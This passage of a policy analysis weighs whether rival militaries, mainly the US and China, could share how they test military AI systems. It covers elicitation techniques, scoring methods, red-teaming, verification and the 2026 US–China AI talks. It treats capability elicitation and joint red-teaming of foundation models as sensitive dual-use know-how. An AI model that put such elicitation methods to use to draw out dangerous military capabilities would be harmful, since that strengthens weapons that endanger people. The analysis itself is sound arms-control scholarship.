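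Some kinds of testing are more like the nuclear devices than others. A better way to check that a drone stops when ordered to would mainly prevent accidents, whereas a better way to find errors in target recognition would also help the drone hit its targets. Guest and Williams think that work on how AI systems interact with each other is relatively safe to share, because it improves the interactions more than the individual systems. Such work may also require countries to cooperate, since neither controls both systems.

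Choosing topics in this way would let a government share test information while still competing. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, advised a congressional commission that Washington should restrict China's progress in military AI while exchanging "select information" about TEVV with Beijing. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Bresnick works, takes a similar position on AI that helps commanders make decisions. It recommends preparing to counter Chinese systems while pursuing talks that could help establish minimum technical standards for them.

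### When the method is more sensitive than the result

A test method can help a rival more than the test result would. The clearest case is elicitation, the search for a model's strongest performance. A general-purpose model may do a task badly when asked one way and well when asked another, so evaluators who want to know how dangerous it could be have to look for the best way to ask.

The elicitation techniques that evaluators find, which draw out what a model can do, can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators found the instruction valuable, and developers built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive when the task is dangerous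 or has military uses.

Sharing a test process can be more dangerous than sharing the result, even if the description does not name any system. Suppose a military tests a model's ability to break into computer networks. With ordinary instructions, the model breaks into 20 of 100 practice networks, and with a new elicitation technique it breaks into 40. A rival who learns the score of 40 knows roughly how capable the model is, but learning the technique may let the rival improve its own model immediately. The technique may also continue to work after the military adopts a new model, when the score will be outdated.

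A good scoring method can help a rival too. Developers who cannot measure an ability have trouble telling which changes improve it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a quantitative test of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build a system that has it. A well-designed set of practice networks, graded by difficulty, would let a rival measure its progress even if nobody disclosed any model's scores.

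How sensitive a method is depends on what it measures and whether the rival already knows it. The prompt "Think step by step" is now common knowledge, so repeating it to a foreign delegation would reveal nothing. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in sharing methods for evaluating harmless abilities, and general-purpose evaluation software such as Inspect, which the British government's AI Safety Institute has made public. Elicitation is probably a smaller concern for narrow military software, such as a program that only recognises vehicles, because evaluators have far fewer ways to draw better performance out of it.

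## Limiting an exchange to process information, and what the limits cost

A government worried about these dangers can still look for process information that avoids most of them. Text it has already published is the safest option, and the United States has published a lot.

### What the Pentagon has made public

The U.S. Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook recommends that test teams measure a machine learning model's average and worst-case performance separately, because a model may perform well under two similar conditions and fail badly in between. To find the worst cases, it suggests automated searches that use each test result to help choose the next input.

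The guidebook leaves fuller coverage of generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to later editions, and most of the material on autonomous systems to a separate volume. Its examples are generic. For example, it says testers might state an aircraft's limits as ranges of altitude and speed, but it does not give the ranges for a real aircraft.

Two other documents describe more of the process. In April 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a framework for testing AI models rather than the systems around them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy, responsibilities and procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. None of the three documents is a test plan or report for a particular weapon.

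Handing these texts to a Chinese delegation would add almost no risk, because anyone in Beijing can already download them. Discussing them would be riskier. If a Chinese engineer asked which of the guidebook's methods had found the most faults, an honest answer would draw on unpublished results. The United States also has little to bargain with, because it has already published its share. An exchange of public documents would be most useful if China released comparable documents.

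### Checking the items in the model practices

The 22 model practices from the Track 2 talks go a little further and list items that states should consider releasing. It helps to sort these items by whether they depend on one system, whether they state a threshold, such as a pass mark, and whether they would help a rival test better.

| Item | Depends on one system? | States a threshold? | Teaches a rival to test better? | Result |
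| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation standards | No | No | A little | Passes |
| Policy and doctrine for system design | Not if general | Seldom | A little | Passes |
| Legal review standards and procedures | No | No | Hardly | Passes |
| Criteria for accident severity | No | Yes, for harm | A little | Passes |
| Criteria for testing rigour, and ways to reduce risk in safety-critical components | Not if general | Often | Yes | Borderline |
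| Procedures for weighing AI risk within a system's overall risk | Sometimes | Sometimes | Somewhat | Borderline |

An exchange limited to process information can safely include documentation standards if the forms are blank. The Pentagon's guidebook, for example, recommends "model cards", on which developers record a model's type, intended uses and known shortcomings. A completed card could help an attacker decide where to begin.

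Criteria for accident severity contain thresholds, but these measure harm rather than performance. For example, a rule that puts any fatal accident in the most serious class reveals nothing about how often a drone makes mistakes. Two militaries may also need to compare such rules before an accident happens. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* suggests that governments consider which types and severities of incident should lead to an investigation, and whether foreigners should take part.

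Criteria for testing rigour are harder to release safely, because even the required number of trials can reveal roughly what failure rate a military will accept. Suppose a military requires 3,000 trials without a failure for any software whose errors could kill. If the trials are independent and the software fails each one with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000. A rival's statistician could work backwards and conclude that the military wants to be 95% sure the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

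A government can avoid this by publishing the rule in words or as a ratio. A rule such as "run ten times as many trials where an error could kill" shows the priorities without giving an absolute figure. In the guidebook's summary, the American directive on autonomous weapons also states its requirement without a number. The first senior review must check that the test plans are sufficient for the potential consequences of an unintended attack.

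How much the rest of that item, on reducing risk in safety-critical components, would reveal depends heavily on the level of detail. "Give every drone a way to return home if its software fails" is ordinary advice, but a description of the sensor that triggers the return would help an enemy trigger it.

An exchange need not exclude an item just because it would teach the recipient to test better. The Pentagon published the guidebook even though its advice on searching for worst cases would help any competent reader do that.

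### Options that disclose less

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar range of options from a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The first is sharing baseline tests and best practices, which rivals might even develop together. States could also publish how they buy and approve AI systems, including minimum performance standards. Naming who must approve a potentially worrying capability would reveal less, and even defining which capabilities need extra approval would provide some clarity.

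By the three questions, baseline tests are safe to share if they are general, though a rival may learn something from them. Minimum standards of performance are riskier because they are thresholds. Naming the office that approves a system is clearly safe, and it gives foreign intelligence services less useful information than naming the official would. But it does little to reassure a rival, since the office may approve everything submitted to it.

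Bucknall and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about AI safety research in general. Of the four areas of possible cooperation they compare, they judge shared protocols (written procedures and best practices) and methods for verifying claims about AI to be less difficult than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They argue that rivals can write protocols based on what both already know. Doing so need not advance the technology, favour one side or expose secrets, and neither side has to access the other's systems.

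They caution that a very detailed protocol on a national security topic could still reveal something. Wording a protocol in terms of outcomes rather than actions makes agreement easier. Governments may also try to write standards that favour their own industries, or let politics damage the science.

Neither side learns much from a protocol that contains only what both already know. Its value would have to come from something else, such as a public commitment that officials and journalists can later hold a government to.

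### Cold War precedents

When the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, Soviet engineers could build and test the devices themselves, so they did not have to trust the Americans. But sharing the designs gave the United States no proof that the Soviets had installed the devices on any weapon.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 tested ways to check compliance with a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to do this, so their scientists visited each other's test sites, and each team measured the power of one of the other country's explosions. In one method, the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the device, and the speed of the crushing indicated the size of the blast. The visitors could measure what the treaty limited without seeing the design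 of the device. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

They also describe how the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have since left, protected secrets during surveillance flights. Countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail the photographs could show. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own.

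A single measurement could show whether a nuclear explosion broke the 150-kilotonne limit, but there is no obvious equivalent for checking whether a military has tested a drone properly. The permissive action links are the closer parallel for an exchange of test methods, but sharing them does not show whether the other side uses what it receives.

### The problem of unproven compliance

A military can describe an excellent test process without following it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a military tests its drones carefully. Suppose also that a careful military would publish a good description of its process 90% of the time, and a careless one 80% of the time, because writing a description is easy. Publication would then raise the rival's estimate only to 53%.

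Suppose the military instead opens its complete test records. A careful military would still do so 90% of the time, but a careless one could forge them convincingly only 10% of the time. The estimated probability that the military is careful rises to 90%, but the records also show every condition in which the drone failed.

Generic descriptions of a test process are both safe to share and unconvincing, largely because almost anyone could write them. They may still become useful later. If a military has said that it logs every software update but cannot produce the log after an accident, its rival learns that the description may have been false.

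The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a similar trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state that agrees to limit its weapons has to be transparent enough to convince its rival that it is complying. But the same transparency may show the rival how to attack, and beyond some point the state is safer with no agreement. An agreement is possible only if the state can reassure its rival without going past that point. Coe and Vaynman argue that it usually cannot, and they find this pattern in cases that include Iraq after the Gulf War and the Cold War arms race.

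AI may be poorly suited to such agreements. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies related work by Vaynman and Volpe to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Outsiders struggle to tell these models' civilian uses from their military ones, so an inspector would have to see a great deal. Countries also build them into many civilian and military systems, which makes an inspector more likely to come across a military vulnerability. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, A is high and S is low.

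However, an exchange about testing does not limit anyone's weapons, so it needs less assurance than an arms control treaty. A state that lies about its testing mainly ends up with less reliable weapons, whereas cheating on a treaty can bring a military advantage. The lie could still harm a rival that believed it and relaxed its precautions. Both sides might reasonably accept an unproven description as a small step, provided neither bases its defences on it.

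Partial checks might also narrow the gap between A and S. Suppose a military says it has run 3,000 trials, and an inspector asks for the records of ten chosen at random. If a fifth of the trials never took place, the inspector would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching the lie while seeing only one record in 300. But the military might forge the records, and repeated inspections would gradually reveal more of the drone's failures.

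Researchers are looking for better technical ways to limit what an exchange reveals. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from discovering new facts. For example, confirming that a model was trained on a particular dataset can reveal less than finding out what it was trained on. They discuss audits whose reported results outsiders could verify, and cite early demonstrations of evaluation environments that keep test data private. They warn that inspectors may notice other secrets on site, and that a partner who helps design a verification tool could build in a hidden way to cheat. They suggest developing such tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

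### Sharing results or testing together

Some proposals involve more disclosure in return for better evidence. Shoker and colleagues consider "system cards", documents in which developers describe a system's intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results. For military systems, they would add the risks of relying too heavily on a machine. This information could help outsiders interpret an accident. Readers don't need access to the model, so a card can describe its capabilities without helping anyone copy its design.

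This prevents theft, but outsiders still have difficulty checking whether the results on a card are true. Because adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do, Shoker and colleagues recommend backing up the cards with joint red-teaming, which would let both sides see the outcome for themselves. An accurate card would also disclose the limitations that an enemy most wants to know.

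Joint exercises of this kind work well among friendly countries. In 2022 more than two thousand experts from 32 countries attended Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO centre. Rivals would find such exercises harder, because red-teaming a foundation model often means discovering what it can do, which is the information a military wants to protect. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint tests may give a partner privileged access to the models and the testing equipment, and so a chance to tamper with them. According to Shoker and colleagues, even simulations can be hard to organise when trust is low.

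American and Chinese testers could avoid some of these problems by attacking a publicly available model together. Neither side would expose a weapon, and each could see how thoroughly the other works. Skilled testers would still have to decide how many of their best techniques to show. Shoker and colleagues similarly suggest that AI laboratories could share test questions built from scientific information that is public but hard to find, to check that their models refuse dangerous requests. However, export laws restrict some of this information, and the refusals cover only known dangers.

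It is also unclear why a wary state would join. Workshop participants suggested offering access to shared testing facilities, and later to data, as a reward to states that accept monitoring. They doubted that data would tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of it.

### The official talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but there is little public sign that testing is on the agenda. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026) urged the two presidents to extend their talks from nuclear weapons to conventional ones and to let military officials work out the details. It acknowledged China's poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 cybersecurity agreement.

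The official AI dialogue between China and the United States began during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. The two countries agreed to keep discussing AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November.

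US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". But Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification, and regards it as a set of confidence-building measures rather than arms control. An incident channel also works only if the other side answers. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the PLA refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

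After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next", 2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

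None of these accounts mentions an exchange of information about military testing. Officials may have discussed it privately, but test engineers are unlikely to compare methods in a dialogue that grew out of trade talks.

The promise of human involvement would still be a suitable subject for their exchange. One of the 22 model practices recommends testing whether operators can really supervise an AI system under operational conditions. Each military could describe such tests in general terms. It could say, for instance, that it measures whether an operator notices a wrong target in time to stop an attack, without naming the weapon or giving the number of seconds allowed.
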